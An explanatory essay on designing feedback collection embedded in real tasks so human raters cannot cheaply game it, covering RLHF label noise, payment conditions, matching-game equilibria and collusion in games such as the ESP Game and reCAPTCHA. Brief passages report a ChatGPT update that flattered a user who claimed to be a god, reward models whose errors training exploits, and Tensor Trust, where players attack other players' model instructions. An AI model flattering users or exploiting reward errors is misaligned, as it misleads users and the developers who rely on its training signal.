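# Designing feedback collection built into real tasks so that raters cannot cheaply game it

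## What embedded feedback is and what gaming it means

Companies that build AI systems depend on people's judgments of their output. Someone marks the better of two answers to the same question, or presses a thumbs-down, and the developer uses thousands of these records to train the next version of the system or to rank it against rivals. A *rater* is whoever makes the judgment: a paid annotator, a player of a labeling game, a customer using a product, or another AI model.

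*Embedded feedback* is a judgment that a system records as a byproduct of a task the rater is doing for another reason. For example, website visitors who took the reCAPTCHA test typed out words to prove they were human, and in doing so transcribed scanned books that software could not read. *Copilot Arena* (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) collects embedded feedback on AI models through a free code editor extension that shows programmers two completions from two different models. Programmers can accept the top completion with one keystroke, accept the bottom one with another, or ignore both and keep typing. Each acceptance counts as a vote. In three months, 1,642 users cast 11,604 votes, for no pay beyond free access to the models.

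Votes like these are also *implicit feedback*, judgments that the developer infers from user actions such as keeping, editing or discarding an output. The two terms overlap, but some embedded feedback is explicit, such as the label a player types for a picture to score points.

A *careful judgment* is the conclusion a rater reaches by doing the work of evaluating. The theoretical literature calls it the high-quality signal. A *low-effort cue* (the literature's low-quality signal) is something a rater can report with almost no work, such as which answer is longer or what a chatbot says about the two answers. A rater games feedback collection by earning the reward, whether money, points or a finished task, while reporting something other than a careful judgment.

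### From a click to a trained system

The best-known use of such judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes three basic steps. Developers first teach a language model to answer questions instead of just continuing a text. Next they collect *preference data*, which record which of two outputs a rater judged better, and use them to train a *reward model* that gives any output a score. Then the language model generates many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the same preference data.

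The usual link between labels and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula. If the reward model gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), the formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at

P(A beats B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)).

Only the gap between the scores matters. If careful raters choose A 80% of the time, the gap that fits their votes is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39.

That gap shrinks when some raters stop looking. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a rater who attends to an item with probability η and otherwise flips a coin, so A wins 0.8η + 0.5(1 − η) of the votes. When η is 0.5, A wins 65% of the votes and the fitted gap drops to about 0.62. The reward model still ranks A above B, but more weakly, which a developer with enough data can tolerate.

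Suppose the inattentive half picks the longer answer instead of flipping a coin, and A is shorter. A then gets 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0, or 40% of the votes, and the reward model scores the worse answer higher. More data of the same kind reinforces the mistake. Raters who all follow the same easy cue therefore do far more damage than raters who click at random, even if both put in equally little work.

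The last step of the recipe makes matters worse because the reward model replaces the raters entirely. According to *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026), a reward model fitted to noisy labels memorizes their errors, and further training then exploits those errors to raise the scores without improving the answers. Over-optimization can happen even with good labels. Lambert considers some of it unavoidable, since a learned score at best approximates what people want. He points to an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers split a preference dataset in half, built a reward model from each half, and trained against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model no longer showed up on the other.

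### How much bad labels cost

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how wrong labels affect training. They treated a large reward model's judgments as correct, made a chosen share of them wrong, trained small language models (770 million parameters) on these labels, and measured how often each trained model beat the model it started from. When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, ten more percentage points of error lowered this win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly when 45% of labels were wrong, but made the model worse at 50%, where the labels held no information.

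*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports a similar pattern for reward models. Accuracy on the test set RewardBench fell from 0.843 to 0.757 when half the training labels were random, and to 0.532, close to chance, when all of them were. A random label in a two-way choice is right half the time, so half-random labels correspond to an error rate of roughly 25%, which makes this result consistent with the earlier one. Neither result should reassure a designer too much, because both involved the milder kind of error, which has no shared direction and is closer to the coin flippers' errors than to those of the raters who all favor length.

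Real datasets may be near the steep part of that curve. Gao, Alon and Metzler cite error rates of 19–37% for crowd workers on one set of questions, and *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* estimates the noise in HH-RLHF, a widely used public dataset of human preferences, at 38.97%. Much of what such estimates count as noise may be honest disagreement.

### Three ways a rater can fail

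The usual failure is carelessness, where the rater clicks an answer without putting in enough effort. Liu and colleagues stress that this can happen without bad intentions, because tired raters who know that nobody monitors them will drift toward labels that take less effort. *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) gives the standard model, in which effort is a burden the rater would rather avoid. A rater who makes no effort is right half the time, and full effort raises accuracy to a level that depends on the rater's ability.

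A rater can also do the work and then misreport their opinion because another answer pays better. For example, an annotator who has read two answers and prefers the shorter one might choose the longer one because they expect other raters to choose it and earn a bonus for agreeing with them. Dasgupta and Ghosh treat effort and reporting as separate choices for this reason. Earlier theory had mostly dealt with people who already held an opinion, like a diner who has eaten the meal, so the scoring rule only had to reward honest reporting. When a rater has yet to form an opinion, the rule must also reward the effort of forming one.

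Raters can also give false reports to change the result. A company's employee might vote for the company's own model on a public ranking, or an activist might mark down every answer that favors the other side. Liu and colleagues distinguish the raters they study, who try to save effort, from strategic raters, who misreport to pull the combined verdict toward their interests. Strategic raters may work hard, for instance to guess which model wrote which answer. A bonus for accuracy has little effect on raters whose reward comes from outside the payment scheme.

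Some bad labels fit none of these categories because the rater had no opinion to misreport. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on sixty years of survey research in which people answer questions they have no view on, or form a view on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. When they dropped the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Laziness can also make raters inconsistent, so this figure does not separate the two causes. The distinction matters in practice because a higher bonus can get raters to try harder but cannot give them an opinion they don't have.

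### Two drafts and a price

Suppose a programmer asks an assistant to fix a bug, sees two drafts, and keeps one. Comparing them carefully takes two minutes, worth $0.60 at $18 an hour. This is the *effort cost*, the extra time or money a rater spends to judge carefully instead of reporting an easy cue. A careful rater agrees with a trusted verdict, such as that of a senior engineer with ample time, in 80% of cases, and a random clicker does in 50%. These numbers are illustrative, but the median vote in Copilot Arena actually took seven seconds. Chi and colleagues think this suggests that users considered both completions, though it is hardly long enough to test either.

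The basic condition for careful work is that the extra reward a rater expects from judging carefully must exceed the effort cost. In symbols, with R for the reward and c for the effort cost,

E[R | careful judgment] − E[R | best cheap report] > c.

Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, state this condition for a rater who knows that a trusted evaluator will look at the same item. Suppose the programmer earns a bonus B whenever the kept draft matches the trusted verdict. Care raises the chance of a match from 50% to 80%, so the condition is 0.3B > $0.60, and B must be more than $2.00. (If the designer checks only some of the votes, the bonus has to rise accordingly.)

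The words "best cheap report" change the answer because a rater who wants to save effort has no reason to click at random when an effortless cue gives better answers. If the longer draft is the right one 60% of the time, careful reading adds only 20 percentage points over always picking it, and the bonus must exceed $3.00. The more accurate the cue, the less a rater gains from reading carefully. This is why *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) finds that paying for accuracy produces little extra effort from people who have a reliable AI tool. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown note that if a cue always tracks quality, the rater has no reason to work and the designer has no reason to want that work.

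### When two raters are paid to match

Trusted verdicts are expensive, so designers use them sparingly. One way is the *gold question*, an item with a known answer that the designer mixes unmarked among ordinary items to test raters. Another is the *spot check*, which compares a randomly chosen report with a trusted evaluation of the same item. *Peer prediction* requires no known answers. It scores a rater by the statistical relation between that rater's reports and those of other raters. The simplest related method is *output agreement*, in which two raters answer separately and earn a reward when their answers match.

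Suppose two programmers see the same two drafts and each receives $4.00 if they choose the same one. Their mistakes are independent, and the longer draft is better exactly half the time. If both are careful and each picks the better draft 80% of the time, they match when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%.

| Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Chance of a match | Rater 1 nets | Rater 2 nets |
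|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares carefully | Compares carefully | 68% | $2.12 | $2.12 |
| Compares carefully | Picks the longer draft | 50% | $1.40 | $2.00 |
| Picks the longer draft | Picks the longer draft | 100% | $4.00 | $4.00 |

An *equilibrium* is a pattern of behavior in which no rater gains by changing strategy alone. Careful comparison by both raters is an equilibrium, since a rater who switches to picking the longer draft sees their pay drop from $2.12 to $2.00. It is a *truthful equilibrium* because every rater makes and reports careful judgments. Both raters picking the longer draft is also an equilibrium, and a sturdier one, since a rater who switches to careful comparison drops from $4.00 to $1.40. It is an *uninformative equilibrium*, in which reports do not depend on careful judgments. Another would be everyone always answering "A", which Dasgupta and Ghosh call blind agreement.

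So the scheme pays almost twice as much for useless votes as for useful ones. Raising the bonus does not help, because it raises the reward for both. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown explain that this is a general problem when pay depends only on what other raters report. If nobody else's report reflects a careful judgment, a rater gains nothing by making one.

*Collusion* is when raters coordinate their reports to earn reward without careful judgment. They can do this with or without talking. For example, if two strangers both notice that one draft is longer, and each suspects that the other has noticed, they can both base their reports on length. Keeping raters from talking doesn't prevent this kind of collusion.

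### What embedding can and cannot do

Embedding can reward careful judgment without a payment, because raters bear the consequences of a bad judgment in their own work. If the programmer with the two drafts keeps the wrong one, they lose time to debugging. When that loss is ten minutes, or $3.00, careful comparison saves 0.3 × $3.00 = $0.90 on average for $0.60 of work. When it is only five minutes, the saving is $0.45, and a sensible programmer chooses without comparing carefully. The break-even loss is $2.00, or a little under seven minutes. This equals the minimum bonus because the calculation is the same, with the loss in place of the payment. The programmer also has no partner to match, so a shared habit of picking the longer draft earns nothing by itself.

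All of this assumes that the draft the senior engineer would reject also wastes the programmer's time, which is often false. Suppose both drafts fix the bug, but one would also let an outsider read the customer database. The programmer runs both, sees that both work, and keeps the insecure one because it is easier to read. The programmer judged carefully and had a real stake in the outcome, yet a developer who wanted to learn which model writes secure code has recorded the wrong answer. Giving the programmer a larger stake in a quick fix would not change the vote, because the security hole harms other people, months later.

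Embedding can make the rater suffer the consequences of a bad judgment, but it cannot by itself make the rater's actions reveal the quality the designer cares about. For that, the designer has to change what the rater sees and does. In *BigCodeArena* (2025), for example, users compare two programs by running them, and can edit the code and try it again before they vote, whereas an ordinary chat comparison would show them only text. Their votes can then reflect whether the program works, but a vote is still weak evidence about the security hole, which does not appear on the screen.

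Users of a consumer product can give a thumbs-up to a false answer without being careless or dishonest, because they may be truthfully reporting that they enjoyed it. In April 2025, an update to ChatGPT made it so agreeable that it endorsed one user's claim to be a god. In May, OpenAI reported that the update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal. Its early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding the flattery in check.

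## Choosing a task that a careless judgment would spoil

A user can press thumbs-up without checking anything. But in online games that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built in the 2000s, a player who ignored the picture or the sound usually failed to score. People played for fun, and the researchers kept the labels they produced. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish later sorted these games into three templates: output agreement, inversion problems and input agreement. The templates set different conditions for winning, and some make it much easier to win without judging.

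### Matching a stranger

The ESP Game, the best known of them, uses output agreement. It pairs two strangers at random and shows both the same picture. Each types words without seeing the other's. Once both have typed the same word, it becomes a label for the picture, and the players score and move on. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the ESP Game* (Jain and Parkes, 2013) reports that by July 2008 at least 200,000 people had played and had produced more than 50 million labels.

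Although the rules don't require true labels, players look at the picture because it is the only thing they share, and words that describe it are the easiest to match. This fails when players share something else. Two friends could agree beforehand to type "a" every time, and even strangers tend to settle on easy, generic words.

Matching also fails when an item has too many good descriptions. *Input-Agreement* (Law and von Ahn, 2009) describes an early version of TagATune, a sound-labeling game, which used the ESP rules. One player would type "cars on a street" and the other "traffic", and neither scored. Players gave up on 36% of the sounds, and the best strategy they found was to type something as general as "music". Written comments on AI answers would have the same problem, since one careful rater might write "incomplete" and another "ignores my second question". Offering two buttons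 instead makes matching easy, but raters can then match by always choosing the longer answer.

### Giving a partner something to work with

In an inversion problem, one player describes something and the other must work out what it is. *Peekaboom* (Von Ahn, Liu and Blum, 2006) uses this template to locate objects in pictures. One player, Boom, sees a picture and a word such as "dog", while the other, Peek, starts with a blank screen. Each of Boom's clicks uncovers a small circle of the picture. Peek types guesses, and both players earn 50 points when Peek guesses the word. Uncovering a car next to the dog would mislead Peek, so Boom has a reason to click only on the dog, and those clicks record where it is.

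Phetch and Verbosity do the same with words. Phetch collects accurate captions for web images by having other players use the captions to find the right picture. In Verbosity, a player gives facts about a secret word, such as "it is white" for milk, until their partner guesses it.

A clue can help the partner without being true. For the word "bull", "hates red" works, although bulls react to the cape's movement, not its color. The template therefore collects shared misconceptions along with facts. It also works poorly for judging AI answers. If a rater had to describe the better of two answers so that a partner could pick it out, "the long one" could be enough to identify it, and the designer would learn nothing about quality.

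Peekaboom's designers worried more about partners who knew each other, because Boom could tell Peek the word by phone. Their server paired players only every ten seconds, so that friends who pressed start together would probably get different partners. It also did not pair players with similar internet addresses, and it mixed in pictures with known answers. Von Ahn and colleagues report that cheating was uncommon. None of these defenses would stop a clue like "the long one", which requires no contact outside the game.

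### Deciding whether two inputs are the same

The final version of TagATune uses the third template, input agreement. Two players each hear a clip of about 30 seconds, and the two clips may or may not be the same. Both type descriptions that the other can see, and then each votes "same" or "different". They score only if both are right, so a player who types a misleading description lowers their own chance of scoring. In seven months, 14,224 people played 439,760 rounds and gave up on 0.5% of them. Both players voted correctly in 80% of the rounds they completed.

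To check the tags, Law and von Ahn had paid workers listen to 20 clips. Of the tags that at least two players had entered, the workers said they would use about 78% to describe the clip to someone who couldn't hear it, and they found about 17% unrelated to the music. For tags that only one player had entered, the figures were 52% and 37%. Some of the unrelated tags were messages between players, who typed "same" or "diff" to tell their partner how they were about to vote. Both were among the fifty most common tags, with more than 11,000 uses each.

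Law and von Ahn argue that input agreement offers no obvious way to cheat, since each player can learn the answer only from the other. This is a good reason to expect players not to lie, but a weaker reason to expect them to listen carefully. If one player types "guitar" after a second of listening and the other hears techno, both can safely vote "different". Their tags are accurate, but they have heard almost nothing. Two similar clips would force them to listen longer and describe more, and Law and von Ahn planned to use data on similarity to adjust the difficulty. A designer who collects comparisons of AI answers can similarly pair answers of equal length and format, which removes the easiest differences.

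TagATune's scoring also helps, because each win in a row is worth more than the last. If both players get the same clip in half of all rounds, a lazy pair that always votes "same" wins 50% of rounds, not far behind the 80% of ordinary players. But the lazy pair wins five in a row only 3% of the time, compared with 33% for ordinary players.

### Why the order of moves matters

Jain and Parkes explain that Ho and Chen group these games by when the players act. In *simultaneous verification*, which covers output agreement, both players answer the same question without seeing each other's answer. In *sequential verification*, which covers the other two templates, one player responds to what the other has written.

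Whether players answer at the same time or in sequence affects which equilibria they are likely to reach. When both answer at once, any answer they both give is an equilibrium, including "a" for every picture. To predict what people will do, Ho and Chen had to assume that players settle on the most prominent answer. For sequential games, they showed that the behavior the designer wants is an equilibrium.

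Sequential games still have uninformative equilibria. Suppose a describer receives one of 100 equally likely words and the partner gets one guess. If the partner ignores the clues, the describer has no reason to write good ones. If the describer always types "a", the partner has no reason to read them. Neither gains by changing alone, but they win only one round in 100, so they have a strong reason to abandon this pattern. In an output-agreement game, two players who always type "a" win every round, so they have a strong reason to keep doing it.

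This advantage shrinks as the number of possibilities falls. If the partner only has to guess which of two drafts the describer has in mind, a pair that exchanges no information still wins half the time.

### A known word next to an unknown one

People who took the reCAPTCHA test wanted to get into a website and gained nothing from transcribing old books. Von Ahn, Maurer and colleagues solved this in *reCAPTCHA* (2008) by making the transcription look like part of the test. Two text-recognition programs read each scanned page. When their readings of a word differed, or the word wasn't in the dictionary, reCAPTCHA showed a visitor that word and a control word whose correct transcription was already known, in random order. Visitors who typed the control word correctly got in, and their other answer counted as one vote on the unknown word.

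Each person's reading counted as one vote and each program's as half a vote. A reading needed 2.5 votes to win, so two people could settle a word if they agreed with each other and with one of the programs. For 68% of words, two human answers were enough. On a sample of 24,080 words from old newspaper articles, the system got 99.1% right, while a standard text-recognition program got 83.5%.

The design relies on visitors not knowing which word counts. In 2009, members of the online group Anonymous learned to guess which one did while rigging *Time* magazine's poll on the world's most influential people. According to Music Machinery's *moot wins, Time Inc. loses* (2009), they considered typing the same obscene word for every unknown word. If enough of these answers outvoted those of other visitors, their voting software could pass the test by typing the obscene word.

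Von Ahn replied that the plan could not work, because reCAPTCHA served more than 400 million tests a week and the group had submitted only about 200,000. Even if the group had submitted them all in one week, they would make up one answer in 2,000. The false word would need three human votes, since neither program would read it that way, and the chance that the first three answers to a given word all came from the group is about one in 8 billion. In a small collection, colluders might cast one vote in ten, which raises that chance to one in 1,000. If they can choose which items they vote on, random assignment gives no protection.

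The group also found a simpler shortcut, which was to type the word that looked real and skip the other. Music Machinery says this doubled their speed, but reCAPTCHA's chief engineer, Ben Maurer, called it only marginally effective because people are not very good at telling the two words apart. The test still made cheating laborious. The reCAPTCHA team told Scott C (2009), in *Time.com Hack of reCAPTCHA*, that the 200,000 entries took hundreds of hours of typing, whereas the group had submitted tens of millions of votes before *Time* added the test.

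A designer could likewise put a comparison with a known answer next to an open one. But someone who can read one blurred word can probably read another, while a rater who notices that an AI answer names the wrong capital city may not be able to find a security hole in a program.

### Asking what someone else would prefer

Preferences are harder to check than words, because two people can disagree and both be right. Hacker and von Ahn's *Matchin* (2009) avoids this problem by showing two players the same two pictures and having each click on the one they think their partner would prefer. They score if they click on the same one. The game attracted tens of thousands of people and collected millions of judgments.

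Matchin collects players' guesses about what other people prefer. Suppose 60 of 100 players prefer a photo of a storm to a photo of a kitten, but 90 of the 100 expect a stranger to prefer the kitten. The storm would get 60 votes if the game asked players for their own preference and they answered honestly, but in Matchin it gets 10. The ranking is reversed even though no player lied or was careless.

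Such guesses show what people expect to be popular, so they are a poor way to train an AI system on what users themselves find helpful. Because Matchin is an output-agreement game, it also rewards any lazy habit that both players share.

### Paying players to make a model fail

Some games collect data about AI models by rewarding players who make a model fail. A player might write a yes/no question and score if the model answers incorrectly. Typing nonsense rarely helps, because the question must have a right answer that the model fails to give.

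Players rewarded for finding examples that make a model fail can cheat if they also decide which answer is correct. They can mark a correct reply wrong, or ask a question so vague that both their answer and the model's are defensible. Dynabench, a platform for collecting such examples, therefore looks for inputs that fool the model but not another person. In Tensor Trust, players write instructions to help a model protect a simulated bank account, and try to get past other players' instructions. Software can check whether an attempt succeeded, so nobody has to judge it.

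Players who find a trick that works have an incentive to repeat it, so a large collection may contain only a few distinct weaknesses unless the designer rewards repeats less. The data also shows how a model can fail but not how often it fails in ordinary use, because players search for unusual cases where it does.

### Can the rater finish without judging?

Before building anything, a designer can ask whether a rater could finish the task just as well without making the judgment. The designer can find out by writing down the laziest method that might work and trying it. Here are five tasks built on the programmer's two drafts.

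| Task | Laziest way to finish | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the same draft as a partner | Both choose the longer one | Which draft is longer |
| Describe the better draft so that a partner can find it | Write "the longer one" | Which draft is longer |
| Work out with a partner whether you both have the same draft | Compare the first lines | What the first lines contain |
| Keep one draft and continue working | Keep the longer one and repair it if it fails | Depends on the cost of repairs |
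| Find an input that breaks a draft | Try a trick that worked before | That the draft has a fault, if the trick works |

The fourth task is ordinary embedded feedback, where choosing the worse draft costs the programmer ten minutes of debugging ($3.00). Careful comparison costs $0.60, which was worth spending when the alternative was a coin flip. But if the longer draft is better 60% of the time, careful comparison saves only 0.2 × $3.00 = $0.60 over always keeping the longer one, so the programmer has no reason to compare carefully. A designer who compares careful work only with random clicking will therefore overestimate how well the task discourages careless judgments.

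Of these tasks, only the fifth could reveal a security hole that the programmer would never notice in use, but it is expensive. Suppose 20% of drafts have a hole, and a ten-minute search finds half of the holes. The search costs $3.00 and succeeds 10% of the time, so the reward for a proven hole must exceed $30. An empty report is harder to interpret, because the designer can't tell whether the rater searched. After a real search, the chance that the draft has a hole falls from 20% to about 11%, but if the rater never looked, it is still 20%.

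## Keeping matching games from rewarding obvious answers

The ESP Game gives two strangers 2.5 minutes to label 15 pictures by agreeing on a word for each. Every match earns the same number of points, and pairs get a bonus after 5, 10 and 15 matches. Players can skip a hard picture only if both want to. Once enough pairs have matched on a word, it becomes a *taboo word* for that picture, which later players can see but cannot use. In *Labeling Images with a Computer Game*, von Ahn and Dabbish explain that the first matches are often general words such as "man". Banning these words is meant to push later pairs toward more specific ones.

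The average pair produced 3.89 labels a minute. In four months of 2003, 13,630 people produced almost 1.3 million labels. Most labels were accurate. Von Ahn and Dabbish showed 15 people who had not played the game 20 pictures, each with its first six labels. On average, they would have used 5.1 of the six labels to describe the picture to someone who couldn't see it, and they thought 0.1 had nothing to do with the picture.

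An accurate label can still be nearly useless. Robertson, Vojnovic and Weber (2009), in *Rethinking the ESP Game*, point out that Microsoft's image search already returned 150 million results for "car", so one more picture with that label added almost nothing. A label like "talbot 1923" would have been more useful, but a player who typed it would probably not find a match.

### A partner that cannot see the picture

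Google licensed the game and launched its own version, Google Image Labeler, in August 2006. Robertson and colleagues wrote a program that played this version with human partners and never analyzed the picture. It guessed what people would add next from the taboo words, using earlier labels to estimate how common each word was and how often it followed each taboo word. For a picture with the taboo words "car" and "suv", for example, it entered "wheels", "vehicle" and "truck", and matched its partner on "truck".

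In 205 games, the program matched its partner on 69% of all pictures and on 81% of those with at least one taboo word. Since 1,105 of the 1,335 pictures had taboo words, these figures imply that it matched on only about one in ten of the others. The taboo list was meant to steer players away from obvious words, but the program could also use it to predict the next obvious word. Human players could have scored without looking at the pictures, though they may well have looked at every one.

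The labels were repetitive. Of the pictures labeled "guy", 81% were also labeled "man", and more than 10% of all taboo words were colors. Robertson and colleagues also measured how hard each label was to guess from the ones before it. On average, the first was about as hard to guess as one of 590 equally likely words and the fifth as one of 180, so each new label gave Google less information than the last.

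Players thought of less obvious words when the obvious ones failed, but many pairs matched before reaching them. The first word a player typed for a picture was about as hard to guess as a random pick from 420 words, and from the fifth word on, this rose to a pick from 3,300.

### Why both players start with common words

Jain and Parkes explain this behavior with a model of a single picture. The words that fit the picture form a list, ranked by how common they are in English. Each player first chooses how much effort to make. A player who makes little effort thinks only of words from the top of the list, while one who makes more effort can think of any word on it. Words then come to mind at random, with common words more likely than rare ones, and the player decides in what order to type them. The pair matches on the first word that both have typed.

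Suppose the picture shows an old house and five words fit it: "house", "building", "brick", "porch" and "gable". "Building" is half as common as "house", "brick" a third as common, "porch" a quarter and "gable" a fifth. Each player thinks of two words. With low effort, both come from the first three words, and with high effort, they can come from all five. If both players type their more common word first, they match this often:

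| Effort | Match on the first word each types | Match at all |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 78% | 100% |
| One low, one high | 66% | 88% |
| Both high | 57% | 81% |

A player who wants to match quickly does better with low effort whatever the partner does. If the partner makes little effort, the chance of an immediate match is 78% with low effort and 66% with high effort. If the partner makes a lot of effort, the chances are 66% and 57%. The player also does better by entering common words first, because a partner who does so is more likely to start with "house" than with any other word.

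Jain and Parkes prove that making little effort and entering common words first is an equilibrium unless all words are equally common, however strongly players prefer an early match to a late one. The result does not depend on laziness, since the model has no penalty for effort, and a player who could think of "gable" with no effort would still be better off not thinking of it.

In the ESP Game, high effort by both players is not an equilibrium, so players who start out trying hard have a reason to stop. This is worse than the earlier example of two programmers who earn $4.00 for choosing the same draft, where careful comparison by both was one of the equilibria.

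### Paying more for rare words

Jain and Parkes then change what players want by awarding more points for rare words than for common ones and allowing enough time that speed no longer matters.

This reverses the order in which players should type their words. Suppose both have thought of "house" and "gable". If both type "house" first, the round ends and they miss the larger reward they would have got by both starting with "gable". If only one of them had thought of "gable", they could still have matched on "house" after trying it. Starting with common words is now never better than starting with rare ones, and is sometimes worse.

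Getting players to make more effort is harder, because a player who thinks of rarer words is less likely to match at all. The extra points for rarer words have to make up for that. Jain and Parkes show that high effort is an equilibrium if, from each word to the next rarer one, points rise by at least the same factor as the chance that the word is on the partner's list falls. For example, a word half as likely to be on the list as the next more common one would earn at least twice as many points.

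How steeply the points must rise depends on how quickly words become rare. English word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which the kth most common word has a frequency proportional to 1/k^s, with s close to 1. For such frequencies, Jain and Parkes prove that it is enough either to raise the score by the same amount for each rarer word, starting from zero for no match, or to multiply it by at least two each time. (They state the result for s of at least 1 in their introduction, but their proof covers s of at most 1.) The house example has s = 1, so "gable" is a fifth as common as "house", and under equal steps it earns five times as many points. If s were larger, word frequencies would fall faster and equal steps might not be enough.

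Here are the average points each player earns per picture if both type their rarer word first. The five words are worth 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 points under equal steps, and 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 under doubling.

| Effort | Equal steps | Doubling |
|---|---|---|
| Both low | 18.6 | 20.8 |
| One low, one high | 14.9 | 16.5 |
| Both high | 16.1 | 24.4 |

High effort by both players is now an equilibrium under either rule, since a player who switches to low effort drops to 14.9 points under equal steps or 16.5 under doubling. But low effort by both is still an equilibrium, as Jain and Parkes prove for any scoring rule that favors rare words. Under equal steps, both players score more with low effort (18.6 points against 16.1), so players who are used to making little effort have no reason to change. Under doubling, they score more if both make high effort.

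Doubling is also more likely to make up for the effort of thinking harder, which the model leaves out. If the partner makes a lot of effort, a player who does the same gains only about one point under equal steps, but about eight under doubling. Equal steps will fail if players would give up more than one point to avoid thinking harder. A designer should therefore make the rewards rise considerably more steeply than the theorem requires.

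### Why Google's specificity points were too weak

By May 2007, Google Image Labeler was awarding 50 to 150 points per match, depending on how specific the word was. "Man" earned 50 points and "Bill Gates" earned 140. Robertson and colleagues tested whether this changed the best way to play by running their program with two separate goals, getting the most matches and scoring the most points. In 95% of cases, it chose the same first word for both.

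Suppose a picture shows an oak, and a partner would match "tree" 60% of the time and "oak" 10% of the time. If a match on "tree" earns 50 points and a match on "oak" earns 140, typing "tree" still earns more on average, 30 points compared with 14. Google also timed the game, which gave players another reason to type "tree".

Robertson and colleagues suggest basing the points on how predictable a word is from a picture's existing labels. "Red" would then earn little for a picture labeled "sunset" and "sky", but more for one labeled "face" and "nose". This is a better measure of what a label adds than how common the word is overall. However, their proposed formula gives −log₂(p) points to a word with predicted probability p, which rises slowly as words become less likely. A word with a probability of 1% earns only twice as much as one with a probability of 10%. If these probabilities are close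 to the partner's chance of typing the word, the reward falls far short of what Jain and Parkes's condition requires.

The designer also does not know in advance which words fit a new picture, or how rare they are. Jain and Parkes propose *delayed scoring*, which awards some points at once and adds more once later games have shown which other words fit. Players can only gain from the adjustment, but they have to wait for part of their score. A larger weakness is that the designer would have to learn which words fit from the players themselves. In the model, every word on the list describes the picture, so a match on a rare word is always useful, but real players can also match on a rare word unrelated to the picture.

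### How strangers agreed on "carcinoma"

Within a month of Google Image Labeler's launch, players began matching on words such as "abrasives", "bequeathing", "carcinoma", "congenita" and "diphosphonate", whatever the picture showed. There is little evidence about this, and most of it comes from players. By their account, the words spread because players could see their partner's guesses after each game and, in the first months, during it. Some copied the words as a joke, and others to score more points.

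By early February 2007, Google was filtering out the words on the list. Players had come to treat certain pictures as signals to start using the list, so when one of those pictures appeared, Google immediately told players that their partner wanted to pass. In March, it temporarily removed the pictures. Rare-word scoring didn't cause the cheating, because every match still earned 100 points when it began. But such scoring would have earned cheaters more points, since few honest labels are as rare as "diphosphonate".

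Von Ahn and Dabbish considered this kind of collusion in 2004 and thought it unlikely, because random pairing keeps players from agreeing on a plan with their partner. But players of Google's version didn't need to contact their partner if enough people knew the same list of code words. How many people need to know the list depends on when players use it. Robertson and colleagues found that people typed a word about every five seconds, and pairs in the original game matched about every 15 seconds. At those speeds, opening with a code word saves time only if at least a third of partners will use it too. But players who have run out of ideas lose almost nothing by trying one, so a list can spread long before a third of players know it.

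Von Ahn and Dabbish also proposed several defenses. A sharp drop in the average time to a match would reveal that many players were using the same code. The server could then pair players with recordings of earlier games, which would not contain the code words. It could also ban a word for the rest of a session once a pair had matched on it. This stops players who type "a" for every picture, but not players who share a list of nine words.

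A matching game's most useful defense is to accept a label only after several pairs have matched on it. If one player in ten uses the list, two of them will meet in about one game in 100, and the chance that three random pairs all consist of such players is one in a million. Pictures that serve as signals weaken this protection, because far more than one player in ten may use the list when such a picture appears. Google was therefore right to deal with those pictures as well as the words.

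### Hidden taboo words and a third player

Taboo words do get new labels out of players, who cannot keep matching on "man". *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Games with a Purpose* (Jain and Parkes, 2008) leaves taboo words out of its model and lists them as future work, so the model does not show how well they work. The program's success suggests that much of the trouble comes from showing players the list.

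Bodoff and Vaknin (2013), in *Don't Look Here*, tested this with 40 players and 15 pictures. Half the players saw the taboo words, and the other half learned that a word was taboo only if they typed it. Players who saw the list typed words closer in meaning to the taboo words (average similarity 0.21 against 0.18). Each picture's labels were also more similar to one another when players saw the list (0.24 against 0.17). The first difference is small, and the statistical test treats hundreds of answers from the same 40 people as independent. The second difference matters more to a designer because the taboo list was meant to make labels more varied.

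Seeing "dog" on the taboo list may make players think of "animal". But players may also use the list deliberately, because they know their partner sees it too. Hiding the list helps in either case. Robertson and colleagues suggest telling players only how many taboo words there are and giving no points for matching on one, so that the safest opening word is one that earlier players probably missed. They also suggest blocking matches on common words such as "black" for ten seconds, but not on words such as "frigate bird", so that players in a hurry benefit from entering less obvious words.

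*KissKissBan* (Ho, Chang and colleagues, 2009) has another player, the blocker, write the taboo list. The blocker has seven seconds to list words for the picture. The other two players then have 30 seconds to match without seeing the list, and they lose points and time if they type a blocked word. The blocker scores when they do, and so tries to list the words they would think of first. Ho and colleagues report that the game collected diverse labels in tests on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks.

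They also argue that the blocker makes cheating harder. This is true if the code is widely known, since a blocker who has heard of "carcinoma" can block it. But the blocker couldn't stop two friends with a private code, so the game still needs random pairing. Each label also takes three people to produce instead of two.

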